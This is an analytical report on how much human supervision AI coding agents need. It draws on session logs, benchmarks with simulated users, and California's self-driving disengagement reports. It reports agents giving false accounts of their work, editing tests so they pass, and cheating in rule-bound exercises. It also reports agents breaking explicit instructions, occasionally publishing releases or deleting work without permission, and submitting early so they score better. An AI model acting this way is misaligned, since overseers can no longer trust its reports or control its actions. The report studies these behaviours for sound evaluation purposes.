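More code saves time only if people can use it without too much repair. In a small study, METR (2025) took 18 issues from two of the projects in its first trial. The projects' own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them with no human help, and its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR examined 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none were ready for the projects to accept. Each had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests, poor documentation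 and badly formatted code.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair an agent's submission. The average was 26 minutes for the four submissions that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Doing an issue by hand took about 78 minutes, so repairing even the failed submissions seems to have been faster than starting over. The simple calculation of an effective horizon is too pessimistic here because, like GDPval's modelled speedups, it assumes that people start from scratch when an agent fails.

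But the repairs leave only 36 minutes to brief the agent, read its code and work out what is wrong. If those steps took longer, the developer would have been quicker without the agent. This makes the slowdown in the 2025 trial less surprising, although the repair times are rough guesses. METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, neither of which they had written. Projects with looser standards would also need less repair.

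In a larger follow-up study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, without knowing which changes were written by humans and which by AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. An agent with 34% of its changes approved, for example, would score 50%.

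On this measure, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI's test-passing changes. Some of the code didn't fix the bug or broke something else, but many rejections concerned style and project conventions. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after review. METR therefore doesn't regard the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. A short comment might be enough to fix a style problem, while a bug that the tests missed could take an hour to find. The study didn't measure how long it would take to make the rejected changes acceptable.

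The newest models in that study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The quality of models' code has probably improved since. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

### What each clock counts

Becker and colleagues' trial remains the only one of these studies that timed people from the start of a task until a project could accept the result, and its tools are now about a year and a half old. The more recent studies cover better agents but leave out more of the human work:

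| Study | Main result | Human time it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 19% more time with AI | The developer's own work, including prompting, waiting and changes after review | The reviewer's time, and tasks much longer than two hours |
| METR, second trial | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | The time developers reported for each issue | People and issues that stayed out because of the no-AI condition |
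| METR, transcripts | 1.5 to 13 times less time | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | Silent reading, colleagues' reviews and work outside Claude Code |
| Epoch AI, Codex | 8% of days worth at least 24 unaided hours | None | The hours people actually worked |
| Kwa, Anthropic's code | About 2.5 times the output per researcher | None, only an assumed share of time spent coding | How researchers now divide their time |
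| METR, Anthropic's progress | About twice the earlier pace | None | All human time |
| METR, 18 issues | 42 minutes of repair, against 78 minutes by hand | Estimated repair time | Writing the brief, reading the code and finding the faults |
| METR, maintainers' reviews | About half of test-passing changes not acceptable | None in the main result | Repair time, and what the agent could do after feedback |

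## How often people correct agents, and whether the need is falling

If better models need less correcting, supervising them takes less effort even if no one changes how they work. Enough developers now publish logs of their sessions with coding agents for researchers to check this. In these logs, people still correct agents very often, but the trend is harder to determine because the models, the tools and the jobs people hand over have all changed at once.

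### Half of all turns

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) is a collection of sessions from developers who installed a tool that records their work with coding agents and publishes the record alongside the code. By September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions by 589 people, and about 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code.

Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish, but their next message corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Claude stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

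Some objections don't mean the agent made a mistake, because Baumann and colleagues also counted as objections messages in which people changed their minds about what they wanted. User interface design was one of the two kinds of work with the most objections, at 74% of messages, perhaps because people often can't say what they want from a screen until they see it. The figures are approximate because a small language model sorted the messages, and it agreed with human judges about whether a message was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases.

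In the same collection, about 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the code that developers saved to their projects. People deleted about 30%, and the agents rewrote about 8%, typically after an objection. In the first release of the data, in April, 44% of the agents' lines had survived.

The two releases cover different people, which may account for some of this large improvement over five months. The number of projects more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. People may also have become less strict. In February, agents wrote virtually all the saved code in under 20% of sessions, and by late summer they did so in over half. In such sessions 65% of agents' lines survive, compared with 56% when people and agents write the code together. This shift can't explain the whole rise, since even a complete switch from shared writing to agent-written code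 would add only nine points.

Code that survives isn't necessarily good. When agents wrote nearly all the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines, about four times the rate for code written by people. A third of all the weaknesses it found were of one type, which concerns how projects refer to outside build tools. The true survival rate is also probably lower than the measured one, because sessions in which the developer threw away all of the agent's work usually never entered the collection.

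### What people object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what these objections were about in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. More than a quarter of the sessions come from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every breakdown between developer and agent, with quotations as evidence. A breakdown counted only if the developer objected to it. The first list wrongly included things that GPT-5.4 marked as problems but the developer didn't mind, and failures it attributed to the agent without having seen the relevant files. A second pass removed nearly half the records and left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

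The breakdowns took seven forms. One breakdown can have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns | Change in share since early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | Rising |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | No consistent trend |
| Gave a false report of its own work | 22.6% | Rising |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Falling |
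| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | Falling |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Falling |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | No consistent trend |

Faulty code, which is what coding benchmarks mostly measure, ranks only fourth among the failures. In a typical case of an agent breaking an instruction, a developer asked for a small database change to allow one column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. Misreadings often began with a vague request. For example, one agent that was asked to add pagination built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages.

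In 90.5% of breakdowns, the only harm was extra work for the developer and lost trust. Another 8.4% did easily reversible damage to the code or the project. Only 11 breakdowns, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to undo, such as publishing a release without permission or deleting unsaved work. The model that labeled severity matched the human answer in only 64% of test cases, so the exact split is uncertain, though severe damage was clearly rare. But developers were watching these sessions and may have stopped some mistakes before they did harm.

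Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of visible resolutions needed an explicit correction from the developer. This is weak evidence that agents can't fix their own mistakes. Only 9.3% of breakdowns had a visible resolution, because satisfied developers usually move on to the next request. More importantly, the study recorded a breakdown only when somebody objected, so it missed any mistake that an agent noticed and repaired before then. Dang and colleagues looked instead at successful runs and found that most included a recovery.

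Corrections often don't carry over to the next session. After a session with a breakdown, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Malformed commands were especially persistent, being about four times as likely as usual in a session if the previous one had them. This pattern is consistent with agents starting each session without what they learned in the last, though it may also arise because some projects are harder and some developers object more readily. Written instructions like those in Fei and colleagues' materials project might prevent some of these repeats.

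### Jobs that needed no correction

People chat with these agents while the agents work, which makes small corrections easy. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent instead takes a written request from a developer and works alone until it submits a finished change for review. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, followed 7,581 of these jobs from August to November 2025.

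In 58% of them, nobody gave the agent any further instructions. That figure makes the agent look more independent than it was, because some developers fixed the code themselves and others abandoned it. The study's figures work out as follows:

| Outcome | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|
| Accepted with no further changes by anyone | 22% |
| Accepted after people changed the code themselves | 14% |
| Accepted after people sent the agent feedback | 33% |
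| Not accepted, despite feedback | 9% |
| Not accepted, and no feedback given | 22% |

The agent finished about one job in five without help, and someone usually still had to read the result. Not everything in the last two rows is a failure, because projects sometimes turn down a change they no longer need.

When people gave feedback, they typically did so twice. The agent took about 41 steps on its first attempt, about 20 in response to the first round of feedback, and nearly as many in each later round. People mostly asked for limited changes, such as simplifying the design or adding a requirement missing from the original request. Step counts measure the agent's effort, but Sohail and colleagues couldn't see how long people spent reading the code before commenting.

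Counting feedback on a single submission can also miss much of the work. One developer went through nine rounds with the agent, gave up, and assigned the same request again. The second attempt succeeded after six more rounds. Counting only the feedback on the accepted version would give six interventions instead of 15. Another developer assigned a request three times and had to correct the same naming mistake on the first and last attempts.

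How often people step in also depends on the person. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* describes 20 people who each did 20 tasks on websites with the same agent, and 10 of the tasks were the same for everyone. Some participants never intervened. Others stepped in rarely and late, then finished the task by hand. A third group kept taking turns with the agent, and a fourth made short corrections early on and handed control back. Participants intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past menus and other page elements the agent couldn't operate.

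This gives some support to the view that supervision reflects habit as well as need. The evidence would be stronger if the study had compared the quality of each group's results, because people who never intervened may have accepted worse ones.

### Whether the rate is falling

The two large collections of coding sessions seem to show different trends. In SWE-chat, interruptions and objections stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, while the time horizons that METR measures grew severalfold. Tang and colleagues found a clear fall between February 2025 and April 2026, when their trend line dropped by about 12 breakdowns per 100 user messages.

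Part of that fall probably comes from a change of tools. Early sessions took place mostly in code editors, where breakdowns averaged 13 per 100 messages. Later sessions increasingly used command-line agents such as Claude Code, where the average was 5. A complete switch from editors to command-line agents would lower the rate by 8 per 100 messages even if no agent improved. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in models and tools are hard to separate in their data.

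Studies differ even more on how often people correct agents than on whether the rate is falling. Baumann and colleagues count an objection after nearly every second message, mostly in command-line sessions, while Tang and colleagues find one breakdown in every 20 messages in such sessions. Differences in method may partly explain the gap, since a single breakdown can take several messages to sort out and Tang and colleagues discarded anything without firm evidence. Neither figure is a definitive correction rate, and comparing an early figure from one study with a later figure from the other would not show whether the need for correction is falling.

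The correction rate per message could stay flat even as agents improve, if people give better agents longer tasks. Suppose an agent needs one correction for every hour of expert work, and people give it two-hour tasks. Each task then takes two corrections. If a better agent needs one correction for every four hours of expert work and people give it eight-hour tasks, each task still takes two, although people make a quarter as many corrections for the same amount of work.

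Researchers can't tell whether this has happened without knowing how long each task would take an expert, which neither collection records. The evidence they do provide is mixed. Agents now write nearly all the code in many more sessions than before, which suggests that people hand over more work. But the length of the typical Claude Code turn in SWE-chat has barely changed, at about 20 seconds.

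### Fewer interventions, but longer ones

Even a real fall in the number of interventions might not save much time. In a January note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa argued that doubling an agent's horizon does not double the degree of automation. He wrote that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labor.

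The simplest reason is that agents learn to avoid easy mistakes first. Suppose a job needs eight simple interventions of three minutes each and two difficult ones of 20 minutes each, for a total of 64 minutes. If a better agent no longer needs five of the simple ones, the number of interventions falls by half, but the total time falls by only 23%, to 49 minutes. The average intervention now takes almost ten minutes instead of about six, even though no single problem has become harder. Kwa also expects new and more complicated failures.

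He says this is likely but gives no data for it. The changes that Tang and colleagues found partly fit the idea. Faulty code, which an error message often helps locate, is becoming a smaller share of breakdowns, while false reports are becoming a larger share and can take a long time to uncover because nothing looks wrong. But violations of instructions are also increasing, and a developer who said not to touch a file can usually see at once that the agent did.

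The number of false reports can also fall while their share of breakdowns grows. If breakdowns fall from ten to five per 100 messages while the share of false reports rises from 20% to 25%, false reports drop from two to 1.25 per 100 messages. The rise in share is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant within code editors or within command-line tools, so the move from one to the other may explain it.

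Data on how many minutes people spend on each intervention, measured the same way for older and newer models, would settle the matter, but very little exists. The web study timed people's own actions, which took about 15 seconds each, but this excludes time spent watching the agent, and the tasks lasted only about two minutes. The Copilot study timed only the agent. SWE-chat measures people's effort by the number of characters they type, which leaves out the reading and thinking they do before a correction.

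The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session inside Anthropic also doesn't show whether people spent less time intervening. Total intervention time would have stayed the same if the average intervention had become 64% longer. That is a large increase, so people there probably did save some time, but nobody has published the figures to confirm it. According to METR's note, estimating the effect of agents on research speed would require records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, from sources such as screen recordings.

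### Why false reports make every result suspect

In the billing example, the agent made two failing tests pass by editing the tests. Researchers call it *reward hacking*, or cheating, when an agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the work. This is especially troublesome for a supervisor because the result is, in effect, designed to pass the check.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. A company that switches models may therefore need to supervise the new one differently, even if the two are equally capable.

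The rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cheating 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next-best model cheated 39% of the time. On both tests, though, Grok and some Gemini models cheat far more than Claude.

More capable models don't necessarily cheat less. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with explicit rules, and they cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the model it used to detect rule-breaking may have missed some. CyberScoop reports that the tendency to cheat was unrelated to capability, and that researchers attribute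 it to how companies train their models. The models didn't acknowledge that they were cheating, and when a user challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up when an agent has many chances to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that its target is very close to zero, because agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent met 20 a day, each with the same independent risk, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days at a rate of 4.1%, and on 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%. Both figures are probably too high for most jobs, since Gray Swan built its scenarios to tempt the models.

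False reports are a broader problem than cheating, because an agent can also claim success by mistake. Estimates of how common they are vary widely. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 false reports per 100 sessions, while Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Much of the gap may arise because Tang and colleagues count any claim that the developer then contradicted, including honest errors.

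Even a modest rate changes how much people have to check. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of 100 jobs. If it reliably reports the ten failures, people can accept the other 90 without looking. Otherwise, they have to check every result it calls successful. Lijo's formula shows how long that would take, with a missed defect again costing ten hours:

| Failures the agent reports | Results it calls successful | Bad results among them | Best checking time |
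|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 90 | None | None |
| 6 of 10 | 94 | 4.3% | 8 minutes each, 12.6 hours in total |
| None | 100 | 10% | 12 minutes each, 20.6 hours in total |

The agent's success rate is 90% in every row, so a time horizon would not distinguish between them. At these costs, people could safely skip the checks only if the agent reported at least 92% of its failures. They would also need good evidence that it did, which can't come from the agent's own reports.

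Cheating also makes checks less effective. If hidden shortcuts take twice as long to find, the best checking time in the middle row rises only from eight minutes to nine, but twice as many bad results get through. Xu and colleagues found that even reports with no false claims often leave out things a supervisor would want to know.

The billing company could easily keep a copy of its tests where the agent can't edit it, and run that copy before the engineer starts the review. This would catch the altered tests without anyone reading the agent's report.

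## How evaluations can count supervision

To measure supervision directly, evaluators would have to have a skilled person supervise every run and time that person's work. This is expensive, and two people rarely supervise in the same way. Several benchmarks from 2026 use a language model to play the user instead. The same simulated user can supervise any number of agents on the same task, but the results mean little unless it steps in roughly when a real person would.

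### Replaying recorded sessions

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents, many of them from SWE-chat. It uses 109 of the initial 11,260 sessions, or about 1%, each with a clear goal, a recoverable copy of the original code and a checkable result.

A new agent receives the developer's first message and starts work. Whenever the agent stops, the simulated user reads a summary of what it has done, along with an analysis of what the original developer wanted and what prompted each later message. The simulated user then stays silent or sends a message, such as a correction or a new requirement. If the original developer complained about a missing test, the simulated user should complain only if the new agent also leaves out the test.

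The benchmark gives two separate scores. For the first, another model checks the final code against a weighted list of goals fixed in advance, and a run succeeds if it earns at least 85% of the weight. The second measures how much steering the agent needed:

User correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only hints at it. New requirements and ordinary questions don't count, since they aren't the agent's fault. Each model attempted every task twice:

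| Model | Success | User correction per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Stronger models generally needed less correction (the correlation was −0.92), but this pattern depends on the strongest and weakest models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more tasks than the two GLM models but needed slightly more correction. From the weakest model to the strongest, corrections fell by 36% and failures by 38%, so the correction score may add little to the task success score.

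Wu and colleagues also tested whether the simulated users seemed human. Four people compared real sessions with simulated ones and tried to pick the real user. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which isn't reliably different from guessing.

The simulated user can't interrupt an agent during a turn. If an agent goes wrong in the first minute and carries on for another 20, a developer who was watching might stop it early, but the simulated user has to wait for the turn to end. It also can't edit files or look at a screen, so the benchmark leaves out takeovers and most judgments about design.

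### A more demanding user

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 75 difficult tasks with complete written instructions from three existing benchmarks and gives the instructions to a simulated user instead of the agent. The user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files after each round and reveals further requirements one at a time. The original benchmarks' tests score the final code.

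With full instructions from the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When the requirements came out gradually, they solved 26.7% and 24.7%, and took three to four times as many steps. Full instructions roughly doubled both models' success rates, which is a good reason to count the time people spend writing them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

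The researchers modeled their user on the most common type in SWE-chat, a developer who writes short, direct messages, cares about exact details and keeps asking for changes until satisfied. They compared this demanding user with a neutral one that explained the requirements when the agent asked. In each cell, the first figure is for the neutral user and the second for the demanding one:

| Model | Success | Agent steps | User turns |
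|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% → 25.3% | 265 → 340 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.3% → 22.7% | 109 → 161 | 3.6 → 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% → 20.0% | 114 → 156 | 4.0 → 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.3% → 14.7% | 149 → 202 | 3.3 → 6.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 13.3% → 14.7% | 165 → 145 | 2.4 → 3.0 |

For four of the five models, the demanding user nearly doubled the number of turns and increased the number of steps by 28 to 48%. The effect on success is less certain because even the largest drop, for Claude Opus 4.8, was only five tasks out of 75.

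Kimi K2.6 is the exception because it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could reveal the rest. It therefore had the fewest turns and the lowest success rate. A ranking based only on how little human input each model received would put it first.

The results also depended on which model played the user. GPT-5.5 solved slightly more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 (25.3% against 22.7%) when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, but Claude Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0% when GPT-5.5 did. Both simulated users had the same instructions, but GPT-5.5 spread the requirements over more messages and inspected the agents' files far more often. Some failures came from the benchmark rather than the agents, because the simulated user sometimes did not pass on a requirement. This made up about 12% of the causes that Raghavendra and colleagues recorded in 287 failed runs.

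### How closely simulated users match real ones

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compared several simulated users on 89 recorded sessions, 65 of them from SWE-Together. Its own simulated user keeps a list of what the developer wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what had led the developer to raise it, instead of following the order of the developer's messages.

In one test, each simulated user saw a real conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next reply, or the next three. A model rated how similar these were to the developer's actual replies. Another test checked whether the simulated users responded sensibly to an agent that behaved differently. The researchers ran each session with one agent told to repeat the actions that the developer had objected to and another told to avoid them. A realistic user should make the second agent's job easier, so that it usually gets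 the better score. If the simulated user can't tell the difference, each agent should win about half the time:

| Simulated user | Similarity to real replies (out of 100) | Wins for the agent that avoided the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Given the goals only | 25.6 | 55.1% |
| SWE-INTERACT's design | 33.2 | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together's design | 45.9 | 55.6% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 66.3% |

Only SWE-WhatIf's result was clearly better than chance. In 96% of replays, SWE-Together's simulated user at some point let the agent continue where the real developer had stepped in. People had been unable to tell that design from real users, so a simulated user can sound convincing and still supervise too little. SWE-WhatIf's user rarely made this mistake, but in 52% of replays it asked for work that the developer never requested, which makes supervision look more burdensome than it was. An independent comparison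 would be useful because Kim and colleagues had an interest in their own design and a model labeled these errors.

Sixteen people who use coding agents read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

To rank agents, Kim and colleagues combine success and supervision in a single number:

Adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

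One way to count supervision is to count the messages a person sends after the opening request. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first overall among five models by this measure, but the order depended on how detailed the opening request was. GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Opus 5.5 third on the 26 tasks with a detailed request, and they swapped places on the 32 tasks with a brief one. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of this may be chance.

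The formula can score unfinished work higher than finished work. Suppose the real developer sent five follow-up messages. An agent that meets every goal after five messages scores 1 × 6/6 = 1. One that meets only 80% of the goals after two messages scores 0.8 × 6/3 = 1.6, even though somebody still has to finish the job. Evaluations should count saved human time only when the work is good enough to use.

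These benchmarks count messages, not the minutes people spend supervising. A message that takes ten seconds to write may follow half an hour of reading. The counts can help identify agents that need a lot of steering, but they can't show how much time an agent saves.

### Why California stopped counting disengagements

Regulators have more experience counting human interventions in self-driving cars. Since 2014, California has required companies to report when a safety driver takes over from a test car, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). These takeovers, called disengagements, counted only if they involved a failure of the technology or a safety concern. Many people ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

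Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise's 12,221 and Apple's about 118. Tesla had no disengagements, but it drove only a single 12-mile trip. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also tested on suburban streets and highways, where drivers generally have to step in less often.

Cruise's average rose from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* attributes this to both upgrades and new testing procedures, so better cars account for only part of the increase. The average can rise even when the car hasn't changed, because drivers intervene less once they trust it, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes.

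Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that publishing the figure also created an "odd incentive" for drivers to hesitate before taking over. Hesitating is dangerous in a car, and a company that ranked its staff by how rarely they corrected their agents would create the same incentive.

By 2020, Cruise was averaging 28,520 miles per disengagement, according to The Robot Report. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had struck her. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Routine takeovers during testing reveal little about how a car will behave in a rare emergency or how honestly its maker will report one.

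California dropped disengagement reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." Companies now report miles driven, crashes, cars that get stuck in traffic, hard braking during tests, and system failures that make a test driver take over. Most of these requirements also cover cars in commercial service, which the old reports left out.

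The replacement, which the industry asked for, also has a weakness. Companies no longer have to report takeovers that were only precautionary, and some of those may have prevented a crash. An evaluation of AI agents would do better to log every intervention and the reason for it.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use the California reports as a warning for AI in general. They argue that event counts support comparisons only if the events reflect the ability in question, the systems had similar opportunities to fail, the conditions matched and everybody recorded events in the same way. As a better example, they cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with an estimate for human drivers. A similar study of AI agents would compare the defects in their accepted work with those in people's work on the same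 kind of task.

### A reporting scheme

Some of the necessary records are simple to keep. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, recommend that studies of coding agents report the number of interventions, people's active time, the type of each correction and the burden of review. Without these, human labor can pass for the agent's own ability. A full scheme would have six steps:

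1. Decide before the test what counts as acceptable work and who will help. The standard should be the same whether or not a person uses an agent. The helpers should resemble the people who will use the agent later, and the report should describe their experience with both the project and the agent.

2. Log each intervention as an approval, an answer, a correction, a takeover or a restart, with the active minutes it took. Those minutes include reading and context reloading, but time that the agent spends waiting for a reply goes in a separate record.

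3. Separate one-time setup from help that every task needs. Evaluators should publish the total setup hours, so that a company can divide them by the number of tasks it expects to delegate.

4. Add the time for the brief, the final review and any repairs, including time spent by colleagues. When the agent fails, add the time it takes a person to do the task.

5. Audit a random sample of the accepted work for escaped defects. The auditors shouldn't know which agent was involved, and they should check some human work too. If they find no defects in 100 results, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

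6. Report success against human minutes, starting at zero minutes of help, for tasks of several lengths. Computing cost goes in its own column because wages and prices vary, and a single combined figure would soon be out of date.

The longest task that still saves people time at the required standard is then the effective horizon.

### Two agents compared

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 tasks that would each take an expert four hours. Agent A has a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, and agent B has a 50% time horizon of 6 hours. If both fail at a constant rate, A will complete 79% of these tasks alone and B will complete 63%.

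Agent B asks more questions, and it links each part of its work to a test or a source, which makes the review faster. Setting it up takes ten hours, during which staff write instructions about the company's systems. People redo every task that fails the review, and each defect that escapes the review later takes ten hours of somebody's time. The auditors find six escaped defects in A's work and two in B's. For simplicity, people's own work is assumed to have none.

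| Average per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no help | 79% | 63% |
| Success with help | 85% | 90% |
| Brief | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Interventions | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Final review | 60 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Repairs | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Redoing failed tasks | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Escaped defects | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Share of setup | none | 6 minutes |
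| *Total human time* | *187 minutes* | *137 minutes* |
| *Saved, out of 240 minutes* | *53 minutes* | *103 minutes* |
| Computing cost | $12 | $30 |

Agent A has twice Agent B's time horizon and requires less than half as much intervention time, but Agent B saves nearly twice as much human time. Most of the difference comes from the review and what happens after it.

B costs $18 more per task to run than A and saves an extra 50 minutes, so it is the better choice if an hour of people's time is worth more than about $22. B saves more time only if there are at least 11 tasks. With ten, its setup would average an hour per task, and A would save slightly more time.

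The audit result is the least certain part of the table, because a difference between six defects and two could easily be chance. If neither agent's work had any escaped defects, B would still save 26 minutes more per task. The result could also change on longer tasks, where an agent with a six-hour horizon would fail more often. The company would therefore need to repeat the test before delegating a week's work.

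### Objections to supervised tests

Supervised tests take a lot of skilled work. In this example, the briefs, interventions, reviews and repairs alone would take about 350 hours. When a new model comes out, METR can reuse its human completion times, but people would have to supervise the new model from the beginning, and a better one might be available before they finished.

Simulated users are much cheaper. In SWE-INTERACT, a session with GPT-5.5 cost less than $10. Evaluators could run every task with a simulated user and have people supervise a random sample to measure how many minutes each kind of intervention takes. A sample of 20 tasks per agent would reduce the human work in the example to about 70 hours. The sample would also show whether the simulated user intervenes too rarely or too often.

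Differences between supervisors can also hide differences between agents. Suppose a supervisor's average time per task typically differs from the overall average by about 40 minutes. If five people supervise agent A and five others supervise agent B, the margin of error on the comparison is about 50 minutes, as large as the difference the company wants to detect. Having the same people supervise both agents, on randomly assigned tasks, removes much of this problem because a slow supervisor is likely to be slow with both. Some of the problem remains because some people may work especially well with one agent.

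Any penalty for human help gives developers a reason to build agents that ask for help too rarely. Kimi K2.6's early submissions show what this could look like, although nothing suggests that its makers intended it. The scheme discourages such behavior by also penalizing failures. Guessing more often might reduce interventions for agent B by 15 minutes per task, but if that lowered its success rate from 90% to 80%, people would spend 24 more minutes per task redoing its work. The penalty for failures works only if somebody finds the wrong guesses, so developers who train their agents to score well may end up with agents whose mistakes are hard to detect.

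The most serious objection is that human time saved, though useful to a company choosing an agent, is the wrong measure of what a model could do if it acted against its operators' wishes. Nobody would be answering its questions or correcting its mistakes, so the nominal horizon is more relevant. In the example, agent A would be the greater concern even though it saves less time. Deliberate misuse is different, because a skilled attacker might willingly spend many hours helping a model. To judge that risk, evaluators need to know how much the model can do with the best help available.

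Supervised tests therefore can't replace time horizons measured without human help. Evaluators using the scheme would still measure success with no help, but they would need enough unassisted runs, on tasks long enough for the newest models to fail.
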